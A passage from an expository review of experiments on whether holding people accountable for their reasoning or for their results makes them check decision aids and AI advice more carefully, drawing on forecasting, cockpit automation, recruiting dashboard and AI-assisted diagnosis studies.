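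Some signs that an aid is wrong count independently of one another, as the cues in the additive task did. A blurred photograph makes a face match less trustworthy whatever else is true. Other signs depend on a combination of facts. An engine temperature that is normal in a climb would be a warning in level flight. If De Langhe's results carry over, having to explain their reasoning would help users with the blurred photograph but would help little with the engine temperature. De Langhe's students also saw the correct figure after each prediction while they were learning the task, an advantage that users of aids seldom have.

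#### Help from one target or harm from the other

None of De Langhe's experiments included a group of students who were not accountable for anything, so the differences could mean that process accountability improved students' judgement or that outcome accountability made it worse. The distinction matters to an employer deciding whether to introduce interviews at all, but not to one choosing between the two kinds of accountability.

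Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to explain their judgements with people who did not. Participants estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four visible features, such as leg length. In the first experiment, with 144 people, how poisonous a bug was depended on the features in combination. Participants made 250 judgements in training, and one group had to explain 20 of these, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce the judgement. In the final test, the average error was 6.2 for this group and 5.5 for people who had explained nothing. The researchers calculated that the test results were between five and six times as likely if the conditions made no difference as if they did.

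The second experiment, with 110 people, used an additive task, where process accountability should have helped. But the average error was 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without, and the researchers again concluded that justification had no effect on accuracy. It also did not change how people made their judgments. It only lowered their confidence, and only when they had just given an explanation. Someone using an aid might respond to such doubt by checking another source, but these participants had none.

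Both sets of results could be correct if outcome accountability was what hurt De Langhe's students. Yet De Langhe also cites an experiment by Ashton (1992) in which professional auditors judged the financial quality of bonds, an additive task. Auditors who had to justify their process did better than those who were not accountable. Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone according to accuracy, so even their comparison group had a good reason to try hard, and accountability may have had less room to improve performance.

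Other recent work gives reason to expect small effects. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) found in two experiments that neither process nor outcome accountability changed people's tendency to avoid losses. In *Hour of Judgment*, a Rotterdam dissertation, Sluga treats the difference between the two kinds of accountability as unsettled and stresses the need for replication. One of Sluga's experiments returns to learning from several cues and measures accuracy and calibration. Another measures how much information people look up before deciding, how long they take and which decision strategy they follow. An experiment on process accountability with an aid would need similar measures, because a correct answer does not show whether the user checked the aid's advice or just accepted it.

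### What has to hold when there is an aid

Any benefit will carry over to decision aids only if people who think harder also seek out more information. De Langhe's students had every feature in front of them, so being thorough meant weighing those features better. A user can think at length about an aid's advice, recalling how often it has been right and how certain its advice sounds, without consulting anything else. That user could give a respectable explanation without having verified the advice. The students who opened unwelcome messages in the experiment by Moser and colleagues did something more useful, because they looked at more information.

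Looking further may also take more than one check. Suppose the software is right 94% of the time and a witness is right 90% of the time about whether a man is the suspect. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated and that, before hearing either, the detective thinks yes and no equally likely. If the software says yes and the witness says no, the odds that the software is right are

0.94 × 0.10 to 0.06 × 0.90

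or 0.094 to 0.054, which is a probability of about 64%. A detective who weighed the conflict perfectly would side with the software, and would be wrong in more than a third of such cases. If a second, equally reliable witness also says no, the probability that the software is right falls to about 16%. Process accountability would help this detective if it sent her to find the second witness, but not if it only helped her to write a better defence of her first conclusion. The flight task avoids this difficulty because its gauges are always right.

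Users must also expect to be questioned in roughly the same spirit as laboratory participants expect. Patil and colleagues note that most participants accountable for their process expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which may have made them feel like valued contributors. Participants accountable for outcomes often expected only a score or a bonus. The conditions in De Langhe's experiments differed in this way too, so the interview might account for some of the advantage of process accountability. Small changes of wording can also matter, such as asking people to explain their conclusions rather than requiring it. A detective who thinks her supervisor is building a disciplinary case might concentrate on protecting herself.

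People judged on their process may learn more from an aid's harmless mistakes. Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* compared participants who felt accountable for their decision process with those who felt accountable only for bottom-line results. Reactions to a clear win and to a win that was nearly a loss differed more in the first group. Following a wrong instruction without causing damage is a near miss of this kind. It leaves a record of good results intact, but someone who has to defend how they decided might see it as a warning. The experiment did not address whether they would then check the next instruction.

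### When the procedure says to follow the aid

The main objection to process accountability is that people judged on procedure will follow it even when it fits the case badly. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, tested this by having people learn to make predictions from several uncertain cues. Process accountability encouraged them to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far. The advantage of process accountability depended on how good the prescribed rules were, on the group's norms, and on how much uncertainty no rule could remove.

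Earlier experiments had little chance of revealing the problem because, as Patil and colleagues observed in their 2014 review, most of them left participants to guess which procedures the evaluator would approve of. Guessing makes people prepare for several objections, whereas employees usually know the approved procedure and can satisfy the evaluator by following it without further thought. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes an experiment simulating an advertising meeting, raises a related concern that managers who have to justify themselves may favour their own constituency's way of deciding, such as quantitative analysis in a research department or personal judgement in a creative one. In a department that admires its software, the expected way of deciding might be to trust it.

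Following a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. De Langhe describes an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which participants judged from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The researchers told them that they would be right 70% of the time if they guessed "honours" for anyone with at least two As. Participants rewarded for accuracy departed from the rule more often and did worse. With only two possible answers, departing from the rule at random is right only 30% of the time, so someone who does so in one case out of ten lowers their overall accuracy from 70% to 66%. The rule was much like an aid whose advice nobody could check, and pressure for results led participants to rely on it too little.

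An employer worried about under-reliance might therefore tell its staff to follow the aid unless they can document a reason not to. That policy would have helped the participants who abandoned the 70% rule. But suppose the aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 60 of them wrong, and a check reveals four out of five errors. One employee never checks. Another checks everything, rejects the 48 pieces of advice she finds to be wrong, and writes down her reasons each time. The supervisor finds a quarter of those reasons inadequate.

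| | Never checks | Checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 60 | 12 |
| Written reasons required | 0 | 48 |
| Breaches of procedure | 0 | 12 |

The second employee prevents most of the errors but has the worse record, so a supervisor who judges only whether staff followed the procedure would prefer the first. In the earlier inequality, V = 0 because results don't count, so a missed error has no consequences for the employee. R = 0 because the procedure does not ask for checks, so the employee gets no credit for making one. Any effort put into checking therefore outweighs its benefit to the employee. The procedure also does nothing about omission errors, because an employee cannot reject advice that the aid never gave.

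Supporters of process accountability can reply that this is a bad procedure and that the employer could write a better one. It could require staff to record, before acting on any advice, one relevant fact that did not come from the aid and what that fact suggests. The first employee would then have broken the procedure 1,000 times, and anyone who only wanted to comply would have to look at something besides the aid. Accepting advice would also take the same paperwork as rejecting it, so rejecting it would no longer mean extra work. The Florence police policy partly does this, since it treats a match as only a lead, but it does not by itself specify what detectives must check.

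The fact would have to be independent of the software's output as well as separate from it. A witness who has already seen the photograph the software chose may recognise the photograph instead of the man. A second program trained on the same data may repeat the first one's mistake.

Even a well-written requirement can become an empty routine. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that process accountability hardens into "bureaucratic rituals", with people putting their effort into convincing superiors that they are rigorous. An employee could glance at a second source, write "checked" and learn nothing. Skitka's students followed more than half of the aid's wrong instructions even when their training had told them to verify every instruction, though they did not expect an interview. A supervisor who holds interviews could ask what the check found and what finding would have changed the decision.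 An employee who had not looked would find these questions harder to answer.

Colleagues' expectations may also matter. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that what they call self-focused group norms made process-accountable people less likely to conform too much.

The better procedure also takes a lot of work. In the example, it requires 1,000 checks to find 48 errors, or about 21 checks per error. That much checking may be reasonable before an arrest, where a mistake can put an innocent person in jail. For low-stakes advice, the employer might do better to require the check only for a random sample of cases, as long as staff learn which cases are in the sample before they act.

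## The case for accountability for results

Requiring users to check every piece of advice takes a lot of effort because it treats all advice as equally doubtful. Supporters of outcome accountability would let users decide which advice to check and then judge them on how many of their decisions were right. They point out that the organisation wants right decisions from its staff, and they expect people who answer for results to find better ways of getting them. Their best evidence comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament, but the forecasters were not checking an aid's advice, so the evidence applies to aids only indirectly.

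### Why judge people on their results

An employee can write "checked" beside a name without checking anything, but can't easily make a wrongful arrest look correct. Patil and colleagues report that managers often assume results are harder to fake than effort and therefore prefer outcome accountability for staff they don't trust. That assumption may come more from distrust than from evidence. In a field study they describe, American liberals tended to want strict outcome accountability for corporate personnel managers, and conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. When people learned that a group they distrusted had manipulated its results, they called for even stricter accountability for results, while people who trusted the group blamed the system.

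People judged on results can manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers cite the food company Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth. Forecasters could improve their scores by choosing easy questions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". A detective judged on accuracy could pursue only the clearest matches, so someone else would have to decide which cases count.

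The argument from freedom is stronger. A procedure contains only what its writers knew at the time, whereas someone who uses an aid every day may learn where it fails. In the earlier example, an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 60 of them wrong, and a check reveals four out of five errors. Suppose a user notices that photographs from one old camera account for 200 pieces of advice and 40 of the errors. Checking only those would find 32 errors, or one for about every six checks, compared with one for about every 21 if the user checked everything. It would also leave 28 errors instead of 12. Someone judged on results could make that trade, and could use the time saved to check the worst cases twice.

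Tetlock and Mellers add that outcome accountability protects dissenters. In a department that admires its software, an employee who keeps overruling it may get a reputation for being difficult, but a record of results would show if she was usually right. However, people accountable for outcomes are also free to overrule advice they can't improve on, as the participants rewarded for accuracy did when they abandoned the 70% rule.

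An organisation that prefers to judge people on their reasoning still needs results to check whether its idea of good reasoning is correct. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, propose comparing supervisors' ratings of analysts' reasoning with the accuracy of the analysts' later judgements. Supervisors might simply be giving high ratings to people who agree with them. An employer could test its rules for using a decision aid in the same way, without judging any individual on results.

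### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues ran their experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory or North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. They could look up any information, write down their reasons, and revise a forecast until the question closed.

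#### The Brier score

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. An outcome that occurred counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance also gives a 20% chance to its not happening. If the event happens, the score is

(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

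If it doesn't happen, the score is

(0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 2, and answering 50% to a question with two possible answers always scores 0.5.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If an event has a true probability of p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

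2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by setting q = p. The second term comes from the event's uncertainty and does not depend on q. For an event with an 80% chance, an honest forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.32. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.40, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.50.

#### What the forecasters answered for

Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to be accountable for outcomes (619 people), process (609) or both (622). About two thirds worked in teams and the rest alone, which made no significant difference to the effects of accountability. All first took a 90-minute online course that taught them, among other things, to look up how often similar events had happened before and to revise their forecasts as circumstances changed.

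The researchers told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible by whatever method they liked. These forecasters received a Brier score and a ranking each time one of their questions was settled, about three times a month.

The researchers told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and that bad luck on a question could not hurt their score. The group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured activity, including how often they updated forecasts, how many links they put in their explanations and how many news stories they opened. The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the course. On average, about eleven of them rated each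 explanation.

The hybrid group received both kinds of score, with equal weight on each.

#### How accurate the groups were

The researchers compared the groups by averaging each group's forecasts and scoring the average on 135 questions. They also recorded how often an explanation persuaded a rater to change a forecast.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast |
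|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group's score was about 16% lower than the process group's, and lower scores are better. On questions with two possible answers, the outcome group's score is about what someone would get by always putting 63% on the right answer, compared with 59% for the process group. The outcome group's advantage was statistically reliable but modest, at 0.23 standard deviations.

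The difference between process and outcome accountability was smaller for individual forecasters than for averaged forecasts. Process accountability worsened a person's Brier score by about 0.018, compared with a typical score of about 0.37 for someone accountable for outcomes and working alone. When the researchers measured plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance, they found no reliable difference between individuals under the two kinds of accountability. The effect on staff who each decide alone whether to trust an aid, such as detectives considering an arrest, should be closer to these individual results because their judgments aren't averaged.

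The gap between individuals in the two groups was almost zero on the earliest questions and about 0.04 on the latest. For the group averages, the gap grew mainly while each question was open, from about 0.02 when an early question opened to about 0.06 when it closed. The outcome group therefore seems to have been better at revising its forecasts as events unfolded, even though frequent revision raised the process group's score. Chang and colleagues attribute the growing gap to learning by trial and error, which they believe standard practices discourage.

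The training itself doesn't seem to have been at fault. Forecasters who reported using more of the course's principles were more accurate, and this was equally true in all three groups. However, several other differences could have contributed to the gap:

- The outcome group received its scores about three times as often as the process group. The process group also spent the first three months seeing examples of good explanations instead of ratings of its own.
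- The published feedback letter for process forecasters tells them at the start that they will be judged on "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)" and then describes only process scores. Anyone who received that wording might have wondered which it was.
- About 85% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with about 80% of the process group, and the people who left may have differed from those who stayed.

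#### The group that answered to nobody

The control group was separate, although the abstract describes forecasters randomly assigned to "control, process, outcome or hybrid accountability". Control group members joined through press coverage, faced fewer entry requirements and used another platform. Their average forecast scored 0.411, against 0.282 for outcome-accountable people on the same platform, a much larger difference than any between the three main groups.

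Accountability may not explain all of the difference. Chang and colleagues write in one place that they randomly assigned newcomers on this platform to be accountable or not, but in another that the control group was neither randomly assigned nor well matched. The control group also received no training or feedback. Training probably mattered little, since in the main experiment untrained people accountable for outcomes scored 0.269, about the same as trained ones. But feedback could have mattered a great deal, and an employer can tell people how accurate they were without holding them accountable for it.

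#### Why the process group's explanations were more useful

People who expect others to rate their reasoning have an incentive to spell out what they might otherwise leave vague. For example, one forecaster gave a 15% chance that anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria before a certain date, and set out the military, economic and political obstacles. A reader then lowered her estimate from 30% to 15%. Nobody announced one, so her Brier score on the question improved from 0.18 to 0.045.

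Readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and their average improvement was the same whichever group had written the explanation. Process forecasters helped more only because they persuaded more readers. Their explanations were also rated more useful, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length and for how many of the course's principles the writer reported using.

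Requiring people to explain their decisions could also help others who use the same aid. A detective judged only on results might discover that the software fails on one camera and have no reason to tell anyone. If she had to explain in writing why she rejected a match, the next detective could read about the problem with that camera.

### How far the result travels

Chang and colleagues connect forecasting with aviation by citing a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising than process accountability did. The citation appears to be mistaken, because the 1999 study did not vary accountability and the 2000 study had no process group. Accountability for accuracy did increase checking in the 2000 study, but no experiment described so far has compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for reasoning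 among people using an aid.

Experiments without an aid have produced mixed results on whether outcome or process accountability is better. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, and found no reliable difference overall. Performance on complex tasks was 0.48 standard deviations better under outcome accountability, while performance on simple tasks was 0.96 standard deviations better under process accountability. If that pattern held, it would suggest judging results when a user has to weigh conflicting evidence and judging process when the check is routine.

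But the division between simple and complex tasks is weak. Two raters scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity, and no task scored above 1 on any of them, so even the "complex" tasks were fairly simple. De Langhe's phone task counts as complex, although process accountability improved performance on it when the features added up. Results also varied widely within each category. The sample sizes listed for the nine experiments add up to 1,362 people, not the 1,080 reported.

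#### What the forecasters had that users of aids lack

Chang and colleagues think their setting may have favoured learning from results. Every question had a definite answer, each person could face more than 130 questions, and feedback continued for ten months. They leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with less feedback.

Many users of decision aids make a large number of decisions over a long period. A recruiter who screens applicants with an AI dashboard might make more decisions in a month than a forecaster made in the tournament. But it is harder for these users to find out whether their decisions were right. The recruiter sees how the people she hired perform, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If facial recognition software misses a culprit who is in the database and a detective drops the lead, the omission error may never be discovered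 or show up in the detective's record.

Feedback can also depend on how carefully the user checks. Alain Vizcay Osorio could show that he was not at the bank, but a suspect without an alibi might be unable to expose a false match. If only the user's own check can reveal an error, users who check more will have more recorded errors, and outcome accountability will reward checking less. An employer could avoid this by having someone else investigate a random sample of decisions, including those where the aid reported nothing.

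The effect of accountability also depends on how much chance is involved in the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. The tournament's questions were uncertain, but people could get better at answering them. Outcome accountability helps a user less if they cannot tell the aid's good advice from its bad.

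### Bad luck and defensive choices

Outcome accountability can punish people for bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers use a simple model from economics in which an employee's result is the sum of effort and luck, and pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to the result. Part of the bonus therefore depends on luck, and a higher bonus rate makes pay vary more with luck.

Supporters reply that luck evens out over a long record. Suppose two forecasters predict independent events that each have an 80% chance of happening. One honestly says 80% every time, and the other exaggerates and says 95%. The exaggerator gets a better Brier score whenever an event happens, but a much worse one whenever it doesn't. Over many events, the honest forecaster should average the better score.

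| Events forecast | Chance that the exaggerator has the better average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 3% |

An employer judging by results would probably reward the wrong person after one event, but almost certainly not after a hundred. A long record therefore protects both the employer and unlucky employees from judgments based on chance. The record would have to be even longer for users of an aid that is seldom wrong, because most of their decisions would be right whether or not they checked it.

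#### Avoiding blame instead of errors

People who fear blame may also change which errors they make without making fewer. Tetlock and Mellers describe intelligence agencies that issue more warnings after criticism for missing a threat, and fewer after criticism for a false alarm. They call this alternating criticism "accountability ping-pong". Similarly, a detective blamed for a wrongful arrest might start rejecting good matches along with bad ones, then go back to accepting both after a culprit escapes, without getting any better at telling them apart.

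Analysts can also defend themselves by being vague. An analyst who calls an event "quite possible" can claim afterwards to have meant one chance in ten or seven in ten. Tetlock and Mellers therefore want analysts to give numerical probabilities and agencies to score them over many judgements. Proper scoring penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and an agency that considers one kind of error worse can openly give it more weight.

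An employer could ask users of an aid to write down, before acting, how likely they think its advice is to be right. Good calibration alone would not show that they had checked the advice. Someone who writes 94% beside every piece of advice from an aid that is right 94% of the time is perfectly calibrated but may never have looked at anything else. The employer would also need to measure discrimination, which is whether users give lower probabilities to advice that turns out to be wrong. Users usually need information from outside the aid to tell which advice is likely to be wrong.

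A detective's safest defence might be to follow the aid, if she expects that nobody will blame her for agreeing with the software. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested related fears about blame in two survey experiments on American samples, in which a judge either agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice. They found no support for the patterns of blame they had expected, whether the judge agreed or disagreed. This is mildly reassuring, but a detective's decision depends on whom she expects her supervisor to blame, and that expectation may not match the public's view.

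### Judging both reasoning and results

The hybrid group in the tournament was accountable for both process and outcomes. Its members were individually about as accurate as people accountable only for outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. The hybrid group's average forecast was a little less accurate than the outcome group's but reliably more accurate than the process group's.

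Patil and colleagues warn that hybrid accountability systems often go wrong because people with two goals concentrate on one, or spend so long trying to satisfy both that they struggle to decide. The forecasters had months to settle on an answer, but someone who must respond to a cockpit alarm in ten seconds may find the two demands harder to combine.

The way an employer combines the two judgements also matters. The tournament weighted them equally and added them up. Under that rule, a careful detective who arrests the wrong man and a careless one who arrests the right man could receive the same score. Banks sometimes use a different hybrid. Tetlock and Mellers describe rules that let traders earn more for higher returns but limit the risks they may take, so a trader can lose his job for making "too much money" by breaking the limits. A police department using this approach would require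 an independent check before any arrest and judge accuracy only among detectives who had done the check. The careless detective would fail even if the software had named the right man.

### Who answers for an AI tool's errors

A recent experiment comes closer to the situation of someone using an aid. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI advice partly because they usually have the wrong incentives. In its experiment with 180 participants, redesigned incentives reduced this overreliance and improved the joint performance of person and AI. This supports the idea that incentives affect how people treat an aid, although an incentive does not by itself require them to justify anything.

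Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered an experiment that varies who is responsible for an AI tool's errors. Participants predict demand for products from two numerical features. Some work without the tool. The others learn either that they are responsible for the tool's errors, or that a separate analytics team is responsible for monitoring and correcting it. The researchers independently vary what they tell participants about the tool's development and reliability, to change how much participants trust it. The researchers plan to recruit about 400 people, roughly 80 in each of five groups.

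Each participant who has the tool makes a forecast, sees the tool's forecast and then gives a final one. The main measure is the weight on advice:

(final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (tool's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees the tool predict 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way towards the tool's forecast, so the weight given to its advice is 0.75. If participants who are held responsible give the advice less weight, they might be catching its errors or discounting good and bad advice alike. The researchers will also measure how far final forecasts are from true demand, which should help distinguish these explanations.

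A second experiment of about the same size will separate three things that the first one combines: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool's output. Of these, monitoring is closest to accountability in the sense of expecting to be judged, while bearing the blame is closer to responsibility or liability. As registered, neither experiment compares judging people's reasoning with judging their results. The registry lists the trial as continuing until December 2027 and gives no results.

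## The case that accountability alone changes little

Sceptics argue that telling people they are accountable often doesn't change how they check an aid's advice. Supporters of process accountability and supporters of outcome accountability both assume that people change how they work once they know what they will have to answer for. Telling users they are accountable can make them take the job more seriously, but it doesn't show them which advice to suspect or give them anything to check it against. Sceptics would rather explain to users how the aid goes wrong, or prompt them when an error is likely.

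### Being told and feeling it

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a study of airline pilots that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. The pilots flew a simulated "glass cockpit", in which computer displays replace most of the dials, and the flights included opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Holding some of the pilots accountable made no significant difference to how they performed.

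How accountable the pilots felt was a better predictor of their behavior. In an analysis done after the main comparison, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other information, and they made fewer errors. This agrees with the link that Burdick and colleagues found in 1996, although the same four researchers wrote both publications and may have included some of the same participants.

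The researchers could randomly assign the announcement, but not whether pilots felt accountable, and those who did may have differed in other ways. An airline therefore can't conclude from the difference between the two groups that making its pilots feel accountable would increase checking. Suppose that half of 100 pilots are careful by temperament. The careful ones check the automation 80% of the time, and 80% of them say they feel accountable. The others check 40% of the time, and 30% of them say they feel accountable. Even if the feeling has no effect on checking, the 55 pilots who feel accountable would check 69% of the time on average, compared with 49% for the other 45. In that case, making all 100 pilots feel accountable would not increase checking.

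Later work by the same team suggests that such differences between pilots are real. How well pilots did on the experimental parts of a flight depended most on how well they had done on a comparison leg and on how important the event was.

The question about feelings was also close to being a question about checking. People who feel accountable for how they use the automation have probably thought about their use of it, and may be describing a habit as much as a feeling. The researchers ran this analysis after finding nothing in the planned comparison, so it is better treated as an idea to test in another experiment than as a result.

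Feeling accountable might still cause some of the checking. If so, employers would need a way to produce that feeling, because an announcement from the researchers did not reliably improve performance. The non-significant result doesn't prove that the announcement had no effect, especially since researchers can seldom recruit airline pilots in large numbers.

### Remembering evidence that was not there

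When the automation gave a false warning of an engine fire, every pilot mistakenly shut the engine down, including those who had been told they were accountable and those who felt accountable.

Many of the pilots did not remember the engine shutdown as a precaution. Afterwards, 67% recalled other signs of a fire, which had not been there. Shutting down the engine might still have been a sensible precaution, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, whereas ignoring a real fire could be fatal. A pilot could therefore defend the decision without having checked anything.

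These false memories are a problem for anyone who relies on interviews. A pilot who sincerely remembers several signs of fire will explain the decision well, and a supervisor who judges only reasoning would have to approve. The pilot is also unaware of skipping a check, and so learns nothing from the interview that would help next time. A second crew member may not help either, because the researchers later found that false memories of the fire persisted among pilots flying in crews.

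An interviewer could avoid some of this by comparing the pilot's account with a recording of the instruments. Pilots could also say aloud which signs they see before they touch the engine controls, although that would delay them by seconds in a real fire. Without such checks, process accountability means judging what people remember of their reasoning.

### A warning about errors and a warning about responsibility

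Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment comparing a message about responsibility with a message about the aid's faults. The 93 participants, nearly all students, played recruiters filling two jobs. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, with a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

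Participants could choose from the first screen alone, but they had to open an applicant's own pages to find the mistakes. These were an overview and more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality. The pages led to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

All participants learned how the dashboard worked. One group also learned that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group heard about European data protection law, which gives applicants the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision.

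In the second message, the researchers told participants that the decision was theirs, and also that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment and would answer questions afterwards about their reasoning. This is close to process accountability combined with an order to check.

| Average per person | Basic information | Warned about errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
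| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Chatbot transcripts visited, first job | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Chatbot transcripts visited, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning about errors led people to look further, while the message about responsibility made no reliable difference. This resembles Skitka's training experiment, in which ordering people to verify did little and explaining the errors did more. Perhaps people check when they have reason to expect an error, and telling them that the law requires checking does not give them one.

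The warning's advantage was inconsistent, though. Kupfer and colleagues measured time, clicks and pages at three levels of the dashboard for both jobs, and the warned group reliably exceeded the basic group on four of these 18 measures. Three of the four concerned the chatbot transcripts, where nobody could have found the planted mistakes. The warned group spent about two minutes on the overview pages for the first job, while the basic group spent nearly four. The warning did not reliably improve people's choices, although it made them rate those choices more highly.

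The evidence against the responsibility message is also weaker than it looks. The message's estimated effect on detailed pages for the first job was 2.15 extra pages, but the margin of error ran from about four fewer to eight more. That range includes the warning's estimated effect of 6.86 extra pages. With around 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The researchers also compared each message only with the basic instructions, so they did not show directly that the warning worked better than the responsibility message.

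Other research that Kupfer and colleagues review suggests that seeing an aid fail may affect users more than being warned that it can. People who had seen an aid fail during training on a simulated industrial process later relied on it less. Kupfer and colleagues therefore suggest that employers plant errors in an aid and point out the ones that users miss. They also recommend reminding users regularly that the aid can fail, because automation bias is more likely after an aid has worked without errors for a long time.

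### A prompt when the physician and the AI disagree

A more recent experiment, which Liu and Wu reported in July 2026 in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, intervened at the point of decision. In it, 96 licensed hospital physicians in China worked through ten written cases online. The cases came from the question bank of the national medical licensing examination, and two experts judged half of them easy and half difficult. For each case, the physician made a diagnosis and then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could keep or change the original one before going on to the next case.

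The physicians were in four groups of 24, which differed in what they heard about responsibility.

| What physicians heard about responsibility | Share of final diagnoses that were correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| The physician alone is responsible | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| The physician and the AI are equally responsible | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Cues when they disagreed with the AI | 0.717 | 0.040 |

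Telling physicians that they bore sole responsibility made almost no difference. The cues added about 1.25 correct diagnoses out of ten, compared with telling physicians nothing. Liu and Wu conclude that liability pressure may not be enough to overcome cognitive biases, and that organisations should build reminders of responsibility into the software where people and AI disagree.

#### What the cues told physicians

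According to the experiment's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, physicians in the cue group saw a message when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. It told them to actively verify the information and to take responsibility for the final decision. According to ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in a public registry of trials, the cues prompted "active verification and reconsideration". Because physicians received the instruction to check and the reminder of responsibility together, either one might have caused any effect of the cues.

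The protocol also lists the AI's confidence level as part of what the cue group saw, but does not mention it for the other groups, who may not have seen it. Knowing how confident the AI is in each answer helps a physician decide when to follow it, whoever is responsible. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need one group that saw only the confidence level and another that saw a request to check again with no mention of responsibility.

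Timing is a less convincing explanation than Liu and Wu suggest. They contrast the cues with fixed statements made before the task, but the physicians with sole or equal responsibility also saw a reminder during each case, before making a final diagnosis. The content of the message therefore seems at least as important as its timing.

#### Catching errors or following the AI

Liu and Wu did not report how often GPT-5.2's advice was wrong, or give separate results for the cases in which it was, so it is unclear whether the cues reduced automation bias at all. If GPT-5.2 was right in more than 72% of the cases, a physician who copied all its answers would have done better than the cue group.

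The physicians who saw the cues endorsed the AI's reasoning and changed their diagnoses more often than those who heard nothing or had sole responsibility. The cues may therefore have worked mainly by getting physicians to give up their own mistakes, which benefits patients but is the opposite of catching the AI's.

But greater willingness to change a diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians who shared responsibility equally with the AI changed theirs about as often as the cue group and were the least accurate. Either the cue group was better at choosing when to change, or something else explains the difference in accuracy between these two small groups. Separating the results by whether the AI was right would help show which.

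There are a few reasons to be cautious about the experiment. The session took about ten minutes, including a questionnaire, so the physicians had less than a minute for each case. Liu and Wu describe simple randomisation, but after they excluded nine people who failed attention checks, each of the four groups had exactly 24 physicians. Simple randomisation would produce four equal groups only about once in 900 attempts, so the online platform may have balanced them in some other way. Liu and Wu filed a plan before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only after it ended. The journal's editor judged the resulting risk of bias to be low.

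### Why it worked in some experiments and not in others

Two studies conflict with these results. In the experiment with five groups, accountability for accuracy or overall performance increased checking. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) describes a combat simulation in which the less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable.

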